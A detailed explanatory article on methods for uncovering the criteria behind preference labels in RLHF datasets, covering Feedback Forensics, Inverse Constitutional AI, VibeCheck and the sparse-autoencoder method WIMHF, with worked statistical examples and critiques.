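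For each trait, the toolkit resamples the pairs 10,000 times to estimate a margin of error, and it applies a stricter test of significance because it tests many traits at once. It doesn't hold the other traits fixed, so in the table of 100 pairs above, length would have a strength of 0.30 even though the annotators ignored it. Findeis and colleagues say that by "encouraged" they mean only that a trait correlates with the labels. They also found that when their AI annotator marked a response as more factually correct, it often marked the same response as longer, more structured and more confident. They think that such links are often real but that the AI annotator's own biases may exaggerate them.

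### Checking the AI annotator

To check the AI annotator's answers, two of the researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena comparisons on ten traits without seeing those answers. For each trait, they first decided whether it applied to the pair and then which response showed more of it.

The version used for most of the paper's experiments, a single vote by Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the combined human labels on relevance 80% of the time. Where both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time. The two people agreed with each other at almost the same rates, 82% and 88%. On average, then, the AI annotator was about as close to the people as they were to each other. (They were also two of the toolkit's developers, and outsiders might read the traits differently.)

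The averages hide large differences between traits. The AI annotator picked the same response as the people 95% of the time for length, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. The two people agreed with each other on correctness 90% of the time, so the task was not too vague to judge. GPT-5 mini reached 96% when its three votes had to be unanimous, but the team chose the cheaper option. Perfect agreement on refusals is weak evidence, because refusals are relevant in only about 7% of Arena pairs, or around seven of the 101.

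An error rate like the one for correctness can undo a statistical correction. In the example of the 100 pairs, suppose an AI annotator identifies the more accurate response only 64% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. It would mark the longer response as more accurate in 57 pairs, and the longer response would win about 40 of those and about 25 of the other 43. A regression on these marks gives length a weight of about 0.59, which means that between responses that seemed equally accurate, the longer one would appear to win 64% of the time. The figure was 65% without any correction, and length has no true effect.

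The choice of AI annotator can also affect the measured bias. When Findeis and colleagues used the toolkit to compare chatbots against GPT-4o, they repeated the analysis with Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Gemini. Where the effect was significant with both annotators, it had the same direction in 95.5% of cases. But for casual language in GPT-5.1-Chat's responses, the strength was 0.03 with Gemini and 0.63 with Claude. The researchers replaced that trait in their main chart with one that had better agreement between the two annotators.

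In November 2026 the team had six AI annotators, including newer models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, label the same 101 comparisons. Each annotator judged every pair in both orders. The team also made a stricter set of labels that keeps a vote only if it was the same in both orders, to guard against models that favour whichever response comes first.

### Properties that matter only in combination

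All the methods so far look for properties that help or hurt a response in general, but some properties help with some requests and hurt with others. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which exactly one response is a refusal. The refusal wins in 40 of the 50 pairs with harmful requests and 10 of the 50 with harmless ones. Overall it wins 50 of 100, so a regression gives refusals a weight of zero, although they strongly affected the choice in both groups. The researcher can find the effect by adding an interaction, a term that lets the weight on refusals depend on whether the request is harmful.

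Such effects are likely in HH-RLHF because it combines helpfulness and harmlessness data. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to score its responses, first from the text alone and then with four added measurements: length, toxicity, whether the response refuses, and how similar it is to the prompt. Their scoring formula includes terms for each measurement alone and combined with the text. They conclude that single features have weak effects and that interactions between them influence what the model learns.

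Their figures on length fit the first half of that conclusion. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

The second half is harder to judge from the accuracy figures. The best model matched 72% of held-out labels using the text alone. Adding one measurement raised this to 75% for length, 78% for toxicity, 74% for refusals and 77% for similarity to the prompt, and adding all four raised it to 83%. The separate gains add up to 16 points but the joint gain was 11, which suggests the measurements partly duplicate one another. They could still interact, and a direct test would compare the full model with one that has the same four measurements but no combined terms.

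The size of the gain is surprising because the model already had the text from which Oprea and Bâra calculated the measurements. Other teams should try to reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

### What a list cannot find

These methods can only test properties that somebody has already thought of. Findeis and colleagues drew their 40 traits from research papers, online discussions of how chatbots behave, and earlier automated searches. The list is a sensible default, but it mostly contains faults that people had already noticed. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), Findeis notes that researchers have observed biases towards length, position and style in human feedback, but have few tools for detecting them automatically.

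Flawed personality training once led OpenAI's models to mention goblins far too often. None of the 40 traits concerns goblins, and probably no one would have added one before the problem appeared. A list about tone and formatting would also miss the renewable-energy advice in the website example. Making the list longer helps only with biases that people can already think of, and each added trait means that every result needs stronger evidence to count as significant. Finding the other biases requires drawing candidate criteria from the preference pairs themselves.

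## How can a language model write down the criteria behind the labels?

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write a short list of principles, and a language model uses the list to decide which of two responses is better. Developers then train a chatbot on those decisions. Findeis and colleagues reversed this process in Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), first posted in 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. ICAI starts with existing labels and looks for principles that would lead a language model to reproduce them.

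They write the task as a search for the best constitution c:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where |c| ≤ n

Here |c| is the number of principles in the constitution c, and n is the maximum allowed, usually five. The original labels are p_o. M is a language model acting as an annotator, and p_M(c) are the labels it gives the same pairs when its instructions include c. Agreement, also known as reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match.

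The limit n keeps the constitution readable. Without it, the constitution could contain a separate rule for every pair, which would reproduce nearly all the labels without explaining them.

The formula scores a whole constitution, but there are too many possible constitutions to try them all. One of the team's experiments tested 400 candidate principles, which can form about 83 billion different sets of five. ICAI therefore scores each principle separately and combines the best ones.

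### From labelled pairs to a constitution

A language model first reads one pair at a time, with the label, and proposes reasons for the choice. It is instructed to write each reason as a rule of ten words or fewer that begins "Select the response that". For the website example, one of its rules might favour an encouraging tone, which fits the label but is only a guess at this stage.

The model gets two prompts for each pair. One asks why the annotator chose that response. The other includes the claim, usually false, that the annotator was looking for bad responses, and asks for rules that pick out something bad. Findeis and colleagues used both because they found it difficult to get flattering and unflattering reasons from a single prompt. The unflattering reasons are very important for finding biases, since a model probably wouldn't otherwise suggest that an annotator chose a response for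 being repetitive.

Many of the proposed principles will mean nearly the same thing. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and k-means, a standard clustering method, uses these to sort the principles into k groups. ICAI keeps one principle from each group at random. A larger k leaves more principles to test. If k is too small, a group may contain quite different principles, and a good one may be discarded before testing.

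In the test, the model receives an unlabeled pair of responses and several principles. For each principle, it picks the response that fits better or answers that the principle is not relevant. One answer may influence the next, but the researchers expected this influence to be small when the model only has to compare two responses.

ICAI then compares these votes with the original labels. It discards principles that are wrong at least as often as they are right, and those relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top n become the constitution. It can also group the leading principles again and keep the best of each group to make the final list more varied.

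### What the ranking favours

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and three principles reach the last step:

| Select the response that… | Relevant pairs | Accuracy | Correct | Incorrect | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 900 | 55% | 495 | 405 | +90 |
| gives a worked example | 160 | 75% | 120 | 40 | +80 |
| affirms the user's faith | 80 | 95% | 76 | 4 | Dropped (would be +72) |

The weak preference for length ranks first, ahead of the much clearer one for worked examples. The principle about faith falls below the 10% threshold, so ICAI drops it even though it predicts the label almost perfectly where it applies.

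Dividing the net count by 1,000 gives 0.09 for length and 0.08 for worked examples, which are the strengths that Feedback Forensics would report. (That toolkit came later and builds on ICAI.)

This ordering makes sense for reproducing as many labels as possible. It works less well for finding biases, because a preference about religion or gender may affect few pairs and still matter a lot. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using more data, generating more candidates per pair, and looking beyond the top principles to those that predict labels well within a small part of the dataset. In their own search for biases, they picked suspicious principles by hand from the 400 candidates, including some that rarely applied.

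The ranking also doesn't account for overlap between principles. If longer responses are usually the more detailed ones, a principle about length and one about detail will get most of their net score from the same pairs. Both can be included in the constitution, although the second adds little. As an extension, Findeis and colleagues suggest weighting the principles with a regression.

ICAI also does not reverse principles that fail its filter. If "select the more concise response" matches the annotators' choice in only 40% of the pairs it applies to, the annotators tended to prefer the less concise response. But the filter discards the principle, so the constitution can include this preference only if the model also proposed the opposite rule.

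When there are few pairs, a principle can pass by chance. In a training set of 65 pairs, a principle needs to be relevant to only seven to pass the threshold. A principle unrelated to the labels will still match at least five of those seven labels about 23% of the time. A search that tests dozens of such principles will therefore keep some of them, so researchers need to check the finished constitution on pairs that weren't used to write it.

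To do this, they give the constitution to an AI annotator and tell it to follow the principles where they apply and choose at random where they don't. When two principles favour different responses, the AI annotator has to choose between them, and the result can depend on how it does so. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) replaced the AI annotator with a majority vote of the same principles, and the two methods agreed only 73% of the time.

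### Can it recover rules that researchers planted?

Nobody knows the true reasons behind most human labels, so Findeis and colleagues began with three artificial datasets whose rules they had chosen. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the pairs with and without a constitution, and the figures are averages over six runs:

| Dataset | Planted rules | Agreement without a constitution | With one |
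|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, lemon to raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% |
| Aligned | Prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| Unaligned | The aligned rules with the labels flipped | 0% | 84% |

The first dataset is perhaps the most informative because a language model has no strong reason to prefer cats or lemon ice cream. The model's agreement with the labels rose by 49 percentage points, so the constitutions must have contained information about them. On the aligned dataset, the model already matched every label, so its agreement could not improve.

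The constitutions were tested on the same 30 pairs used to write them, so these results don't show that the principles would predict new labels. A small reward model fine-tuned on the same pairs matched all 30 labels in each dataset, probably because it had memorised them.

The published constitutions also suggest that the paper states one of its rules the wrong way round. The stated rule is to prefer green to blue, but the best constitution for that dataset has two principles in favour of blue. A constitution that got all ten colour pairs wrong could not have scored 97%, the highest score in the six runs, so the labels probably favoured blue.

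The researchers also used the orthogonal dataset to choose n, the number of principles. Average agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles would be enough for three planted rules if each captured a different rule, but ICAI sometimes writes two principles for the same rule or words one too vaguely, and using five leaves some room for these errors.

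### AlpacaEval with the labels flipped

The next test used human labels from AlpacaEval. Findeis and colleagues labeled each pair with the majority choice of its four annotators and broke ties at random. In each run, they drew 65 pairs to write a constitution and another 65 to test it.

GPT-4o matched 73% of the original labels without a constitution and 68% with one. The constitution gave readers an explanation of the data and reduced agreement only slightly, but the 68% is weak evidence that the explanation is right. GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences, so it could have scored about the same while making little use of the principles.

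The researchers therefore flipped every label in a second version of the dataset, so that the response most annotators had rejected became the preferred one. GPT-4o's own preferences now tended to conflict with the labels, so any success had to come from the constitution. GPT-4o's choices matched the flipped labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. On a larger split of the data, with 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for testing it, the figures were 34% and 61%.

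Other methods did worse on the flipped labels. In one, GPT-4o wrote principles for each pair without access to any labels and matched 30%. These principles express the model's own idea of a good response, which suggests that ICAI's improvement came from using the labels. The small reward model never matched more than 50% of flipped labels, even after fine-tuning on the training pairs.

However, simply reversing GPT-4o's ordinary choices did better, matching 72% of the flipped labels. A constitution that amounted to "select the worse response" could therefore score at least as well as ICAI's did. The best published constitution for the flipped labels is partly of this kind, since it includes principles that favour nonsensical logic and less engaging language. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", so that it chooses the worse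 response even in pairs that none of the principles covers.

The 66% shows that ICAI detected the overall direction of the labels. It is much weaker evidence that the individual principles are correct, because a constitution could score well with one apt principle and four useless ones. A reader can judge a single principle by its relevance and accuracy.

To test whether other models could also use GPT-4o's principles, the researchers gave two Claude 3 models the constitution that had done best on its training pairs. On the flipped test labels, agreement rose from 24% to 59% for Opus, from 37% to 60% for the smaller Haiku, and from 26% to 70% for GPT-4o itself. The principles evidently work similarly for models from another developer, though those models benefited less than GPT-4o did. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from GPT-4o's constitutions in the main experiment, where its agreement rose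 from 36% to 39%. A poor score can therefore mean that the AI annotator failed to follow a good constitution.

### Smaller sets of labels

Developers could use a constitution to extend a small set of human labels to new pairs. Findeis and colleagues tried this with HH-RLHF. They wrote constitutions from 100 pairs of the helpfulness or harmlessness data, and GPT-4o mini used them to label 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. The model agreed with the workers more often with a constitution than without one.

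Every harmlessness constitution had a principle against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness constitutions often had principles about a helpful tone and engaging with the user. Neither kind worked well on the other's data. These constitutions describe the conflict that Siththaranjan and colleagues had detected in the combined data. But Findeis and colleagues had already separated the two kinds of label, so this didn't test whether ICAI can discover two sets of instructions in a mixed dataset.

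They also wrote constitutions for groups of PRISM participants and for two visitors to Chatbot Arena, who had cast only 9 and 12 votes. When tested on the same votes it was written from, each visitor's constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with that visitor, from 83% to 93% for one and from 89% to 94% for the other. With so few votes, that is about one extra match for the first visitor and, on average, half a match for the second. Some of the principles were also so specific, such as one about the historical timeline of the Beatles, that they may describe a single vote accurately but would hardly help to predict the next one.

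### Which steps matter most

To find out what each step contributes, the researchers changed or removed one at a time. The table gives average agreement over six runs:

| Version of ICAI | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| One neutral prompt for proposing principles | 82% | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Principles proposed from five pairs at a time | 83% | 98% | 69% | 72% |
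| Near-duplicates kept | 80% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| No testing or filtering | 52% | 69% | 31% | 41% |

Removing the testing and filtering lowered performance the most, by 23 to 53 points. Without those steps, ICAI picked principles at random from the proposals and did worse than chance on both sets of flipped labels. This suggests that a language model's explanation of a single choice is not very useful until someone has checked it against many other choices.

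The other changes are harder to interpret because results varied a lot between runs. With one neutral prompt, agreement on the unaligned dataset fell by 22 points on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 31 points. The drop is at least in the expected direction, since describing those labels requires unflattering principles.

Keeping near-duplicates made little difference. According to the paper's discussion, it helped on the orthogonal dataset and hurt on the aligned one, but the paper's figures, which are used here, show the reverse. Findeis and colleagues think that repeating a principle may help when a model tends not to follow it, which would fit the small gain on flipped AlpacaEval labels. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases, because this leaves fewer principles to test and makes the final list easier to read.

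All of these experiments used older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, versions of GPT-4o from May and July 2024, and Claude 3) that developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may well be better at following principles that go against their preferences, since GPT-4o could do this and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't. They might also propose subtler principles, but that needs a new test. The test should be affordable, because the researchers estimated that repeating their main experiments would cost about $52.

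### Comparing groups of texts

Before ICAI, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues built similar systems, described in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) and a follow-up a year later. These systems use a language model to propose differences between two collections of text, such as "set A contains more X", and then test which of these statements hold.

If a researcher applied this approach to preference data by putting all the chosen responses in one collection and all the rejected ones in the other, each response would be separated from the one it was compared with. A chosen poem might end up next to rejected computer code, and the large differences between topics could hide the small differences that decided each comparison.

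*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the responses in pairs. It looks for "vibes", meaning scales on which two chatbots differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads a few responses from both chatbots and proposes scales. Two other language models then judge which response in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and a judgement that changes with the order counts as a tie.

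VibeCheck drops scales on which the two judges rarely agree and scales that do little to separate the chatbots. It then fits two logistic regressions on the remaining scales, the first to predict which chatbot wrote a response and the second to predict which response people preferred. Next, GPT-4o looks for new scales in the pairs that the first regression misclassified. ICAI has no second round like this, but its developers consider adding one promising.

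Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to find out why Chatbot Arena's visitors liked Llama 3 70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, even though those two models did better on traditional benchmarks. Llama's responses were friendlier. They were also funnier, used more bold and italic text, and commented less on ethics, all of which visitors tended to prefer. The preference for humour held for writing prompts but reversed for science and coding, where logical rigour mattered most.

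VibeCheck's scales identified the chatbot correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a generic list of ten scales from GPT-4o. Both sets predicted visitors' preferences only 61% of the time. VibeCheck may do no better on preferences because it selects scales for how well they separate the chatbots, on the assumption that they matter to users.

VibeCheck's results on mathematics need even more caution. AI annotators chose the better solution to problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B had solved, and VibeCheck's scales predicted 73% of those choices. But GPT-4o won 76% of the comparisons, so always guessing GPT-4o would have been slightly more accurate.

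Dunlap and colleagues also compared the scales with ten observations people had made in an earlier study, in which 200 annotators compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of these, including ChatGPT's formality and its longer answers. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it keeps strictly to the question while people digress. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these omissions to GPT-4o, which proposed the scales and may share ChatGPT's weaknesses. If they are right, ICAI has the same limitation, since a language model can't propose "select the response that invents facts" unless it recognises that the facts are invented.

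### Several explanations for the same choice

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that ICAI misses much of the reasoning behind complex choices because it collects explanations in a single pass. They have a language model play different characters, or personas, in a structured debate that produces rival explanations, and they derive principles from the debate. An AI annotator or a decision tree then applies the principles. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last, so it can express a rule such as "prefer humour, but only if the plot makes sense".

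Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on two collections of preferences about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. On average, it predicted preferences better than earlier principle-based methods and a prompt that told the model to deliberate. They also report that AI annotators preferred the method's constitutions. The prediction result is stronger evidence, because an AI annotator may like a constitution for being well written, whether or not it describes the labels.

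Human approval has the same limitation, because a principle that readers find objectionable may be the most useful one for finding biases. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which people rated ICAI's principles and others grounded in human reasons and values. When participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either kind.

### Grouping the pairs first

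Timothy Kostolansky's master's thesis at MIT, also called *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), took the steps in a different order. He embedded whole preference pairs, grouped similar pairs, and had a language model write principles for each group. If the pairs in a group had shared a reason for the annotator's choice, one principle could have described them all.

He tried this on HH-RLHF and on a version of it that he had relabelled with known principles. The groups made sense, but they followed the topics of the conversations instead of the preferences, and he concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution. This happens because two questions about cooking, for example, will have similar embeddings even if one annotator chose the shorter answer and the other chose the more accurate one. A question about tax may involve the same preference for short answers and still land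 in a distant group.

ICAI avoids this by proposing principles first and then grouping them, since "select the shorter response" means the same thing whatever the conversation was about. It still relies on a language model to propose the principle from one pair. Kostolansky lists sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as one direction for further work. These methods can represent a pair as a combination of several features, so they can capture both its topic and the length of its answers instead of assigning it to a single group.

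## How can criteria be discovered from measured differences between responses?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), which Movva and colleagues first posted in October 2025, starts from measurements of the responses, whereas ICAI starts from a language model's guess about why an annotator made a particular choice. WIMHF converts every response into numbers, looks for differences that recur across thousands of pairs, and has a language model name those differences before it uses the labels.

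### Measurable and expressed preferences

This order follows from how Movva and colleagues divide the making of a dataset into prompts, responses and labels. The response term, Pr(r_A, r_B | p), describes how models generate the two responses, and therefore which properties differ between them. The label term, Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p), describes how annotators choose between the responses. A property is a *measurable preference* if the responses in a dataset's pairs differ on it, and also an *expressed preference* if it predicts the label.

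If both responses in every pair are secular, for example, the labels would be the same whether annotators liked or disliked religious responses, and collecting more labels on the same pairs would not help. If the responses differ in religious values but a regression gives that property a weight near zero, the dataset contains evidence that annotators did not consistently choose based on it. A list of expressed preferences omits religious values in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

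Finding which preferences are measurable requires no labels, so a developer can generate candidate responses, check how they differ, and generate more varied ones before paying annotators.

WIMHF grew out of a more general method by some of the same researchers for generating hypotheses about labelled texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains that the earlier method first selects the features that best predict the label and then has a language model describe only those. WIMHF describes all the features first, so it can also report differences that annotators ignored.

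### Turning a pair into numbers

Like ICAI, WIMHF uses an embedding model, but it applies the model to whole responses. The model, from OpenAI, turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers called an embedding. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that each concept usually affects many of the numbers and each number reflects many concepts, so no single number stands for politeness or humour.

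Movva and colleagues embed the two responses separately and subtract one list from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Subtraction removes much of what the responses share. In the website example, both responses are about building a website, so that subject largely cancels out, leaving mostly the encouragement on one side and the renewable energy on the other. Kostolansky's groups failed because they followed the topics of the conversations, and subtraction should help with that problem.

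In an invented example with three numbers per embedding instead of 1,536, response A has the embedding (0.52, 0.10, 0.33) and response B has (0.21, 0.49, 0.44). Subtracting B from A gives (0.31, −0.39, −0.11), which nobody could interpret as a criterion.

### Rewriting the difference as a few features

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few of the numbers in that layer, called features, can be active (other than zero) for any one input. WIMHF's version works in two steps:

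z = S(W_e · e_Δ + b_e)

ê_Δ = W_d · z + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which calculates a value for each feature from the embedding difference. S keeps the strongest values and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which approximates the difference using the few remaining values. Each column of W_d holds one feature's direction, a list of 1,536 numbers. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's value and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the rebuilt difference ê_Δ as close as possible to the original.

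Suppose one feature in the invented example has the direction (−0.3, 0.4, 0.1). A value of −1 multiplies this direction by −1 and gives (0.3, −0.4, −0.1), which is almost exactly the difference between A and B, so one number can replace three. If only one response gives environmental advice in each of the pairs where this feature is strongest, someone can name the feature "sustainability". The −1 then means that response B has more of it.

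Such features are often easy to name because only a few can be active for each pair. Under this limit, the network describes pairs best when each feature matches a difference that often occurs as a unit.

O'Neill and colleagues were the first to train sparse autoencoders on text embeddings. They used the abstracts of about 425,000 scientific papers and focused on networks with 3,072 to 9,216 features. One language model named each feature, and another used the name to predict whether the feature would be active for a given abstract. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy.

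WIMHF uses only 32 features, with about four active in an average pair, because two responses to the same prompt differ in few ways. The number varies between pairs because the network keeps the strongest values across a whole batch. If it keeps 400 values for 100 pairs, for example, a pair of very different responses might have seven and a pair of near-duplicates only one. The network is also trained to reconstruct the difference from its first eight features alone, so those tend to capture broad differences and the others finer ones. Each dataset has its own network.

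Networks with more than 32 features were no better at predicting labels, and the share of features that were both nameable and distinct fell from 39% with 32 features to 29% with 128. (The 39% does not match the 18 out of 32, or 56%, that the researchers report elsewhere for the same setting, so the two counts probably used different standards.) The number of distinct features still grew, from 24 to 72 in Community Alignment, so someone looking for rare biases might prefer the larger network despite the duplicates.

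### Why the signs matter

Many sparse autoencoders replace negative values with zero. When the input is the difference between two responses, A and B, a zero could mean either that neither response has the property or that B has more of it. Movva and colleagues found that these autoencoders learned two features for the same concept, one for its presence in A and one for its presence in B.

The features can therefore take negative values. A positive value means response A has more of the property, a negative value means response B does, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish them. One feature can then represent differences that would otherwise need two, which matters when there are only 32.

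### Naming a feature and checking the name

For each feature, the researchers draw five pairs at random from the 5% with the highest values and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes response A from response B. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5 has to state the difference as a property of response A, which explains why many published descriptions are negative, such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions".

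GPT-5 is also told that the two responses differ along a single axis. This isn't true of most pairs, but it leads the model to look for what the five examples have in common. The model can still pick the wrong difference, so each description must pass a test on pairs that GPT-5 did not use to write it.

The test uses 300 random pairs in which the feature is active. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, receives the description and both responses, then outputs +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The description's *fidelity* is the correlation between these outputs and the feature's values. A fidelity of 0 means the description doesn't help predict the feature's values. Even an ideal description would usually score below 1, because the outputs take only three values and the feature's values vary in size. The researchers keep the description with the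 highest fidelity.

WIMHF then tests whether each description's fidelity could be due to chance. With 32 features and the usual 5% threshold, one or two descriptions would be expected to pass even if all of them were useless. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each description needs a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The rest of the analysis uses only the features whose descriptions pass.

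This test is strict about whether a description is related to its feature, but it doesn't require a close fit. With 300 pairs, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The researchers call the features that pass "high-fidelity", which could mislead a reader who doesn't check the scores. The reported fidelity is also slightly too high because they use the same score to pick the best of five descriptions. Movva and colleagues advise treating each description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on it.

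### From features to expressed preferences

The labels now come in. For each feature, the researchers fit a separate logistic regression:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x)

Here y = 1 means that the annotator chose A, z is the feature's value, and x is the difference in word count between the responses. The constant α accounts for any general tendency to choose A. Including x keeps a feature from seeming predictive merely because it accompanies longer responses. Without this control, several of the leading features are proxies for response length.

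Movva and colleagues put z on a common scale, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies A's odds of winning by e^β. If β is 0.4, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.49, and an even chance becomes about 60%. The researchers write that e^β multiplies the *log-odds*, which must be a slip. The log-odds of an even chance are zero, and multiplying them would leave them at zero, so no feature could affect an evenly matched pair.

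They also report a more readable figure, the change in win rate. This is how much A's predicted chance of winning changes when A rather than B has more of the property, with length held constant. For the sustainability feature in Community Alignment, the change is −34 percentage points. Because the order of the responses is random, the response with more about sustainability wins roughly 33% of the time and the other one 67%. The 34 points are the gap between these two rates, not a drop from 50%.

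Apart from the adjustment for length, this is the same quantity as κ in Feedback Forensics, which here is 2 × (0.33 − 0.5) = −0.34. The sustainability feature is active in 13% of pairs, so its strength on that toolkit's scale would be about −0.04.

Ranking features by β favours rare but decisive criteria more than ICAI's ranking does. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, ICAI kept the principle about worked examples (160 pairs, 75% accuracy) and dropped the one about affirming the user's faith (80 pairs, 95% accuracy). If each criterion had a feature that was equally strong wherever it applied, β would be about 0.44 for worked examples and 0.83 for faith, so faith would rank first.

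But a criterion can only be ranked if the autoencoder has learned a feature for it. With four of 32 features active at a time, the average feature is active in one pair out of eight. The rarest features that Movva and colleagues list are active in 1 or 2% of pairs. A difference that occurs in only a few dozen pairs probably improves the reconstruction too little to get its own feature.

The regressions don't establish causes either. Each one controls for length but not for the other 31 features, so when two features often occur together, both can predict the same choices even if only one influenced them. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features only correlate with the annotators' choices, but point out that a chatbot trained on the labels can still learn these correlations.

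### How well the features predict labels

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets and focused on five. To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture, they predicted the labels from all the features together and measured accuracy by AUC (area under the ROC curve). If we draw one random pair in which the annotator chose response A and another in which the annotator chose response B, AUC is the probability that the method gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

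For comparison, the researchers fitted a regression to all 1,536 numbers in the embedding differences and also trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset. The last column shows how much of the reward model's improvement over guessing the features achieved:

| Dataset | WIMHF features | Embedding differences | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
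| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit comparisons | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares; calculating the share from the average AUCs would give 65%. Either way, a few dozen features recover most of what a reward model learns from the text, and nearly all of it on Chatbot Arena. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings can predict.

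HH-RLHF is the clear exception. Most of the loss there happens before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embedding differences give an AUC of only 0.647. One likely reason is that the embeddings cover the responses but not the prompt, so refusals get the same weight whether the request was harmful or harmless. Letting the effect of a response depend on its prompt raised the AUC for HH-RLHF to 0.674. Across all the datasets, adding the prompt gained less than 0.01. Movva and colleagues suspect the gain was small because responses usually reveal what the prompt asked for.

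None of these figures depends on the descriptions. The regression uses the features' values, so the AUC would be the same even if GPT-5 had described every feature wrongly.

### Whether the descriptions fit

To test whether a sparse autoencoder is necessary, the researchers replaced it with two simpler methods and kept the rest of the procedure the same. One was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which the embedding differences vary most. The other used the 32 most variable of the 1,536 numbers.

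On average over the seven datasets, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features got a description that passed the fidelity test, compared with 12.7 of the most variable numbers and 4.9 of the principal components. This is good evidence that sparsity makes the features easier to name. PCA gives each pair a score on every component, so a component can easily mix several differences that have no common name.

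Average fidelity was only 0.33 for the autoencoder, compared with 0.20 for the most variable numbers and 0.13 for PCA. On a typical dataset, about 12 features fail the test. WIMHF excludes them when it lists preferences, even if they predict the labels.

Community Alignment allows a different check because some annotators explained their choices. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each of 5,000 explanations not used in training mentioned any of the response pair's four most active features. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when four random inactive features were used instead.

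So the active features often concern something the annotator noticed. Random features probably scored high because some descriptions are broad, such as the one about direct, practical suggestions. GPT-5 was also told to ignore direction, so an annotator's praise for a list counted as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. The test therefore supports the choice of features but not the signs of their effects.

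Three machine-learning researchers who had not worked on the paper also rated 47 features from five datasets. By median rating, all 47 descriptions were clear and 41 were helpful, meaning that someone studying the dataset would want to explore them further. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test". A clear and intriguing description can still be wrong about the data, so the fidelity scores are better evidence of accuracy.

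The researchers also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model and with a different random starting point. The published examples mostly look alike across runs. For instance, "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" was matched with "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". But the researchers matched each feature to the closest one in the other run, so every feature has a match even if the two aren't similar. One feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts was matched with one about brief, unspecific answers. The paper doesn't give an overall score for agreement between runs.

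### The comparison with ICAI

Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with ICAI, using ICAI's published code. They took the top ten preferences from each method on five datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, Reddit comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related preferences. They put each set of ten in a single regression, along with length, and counted how many significantly predicted the labels.

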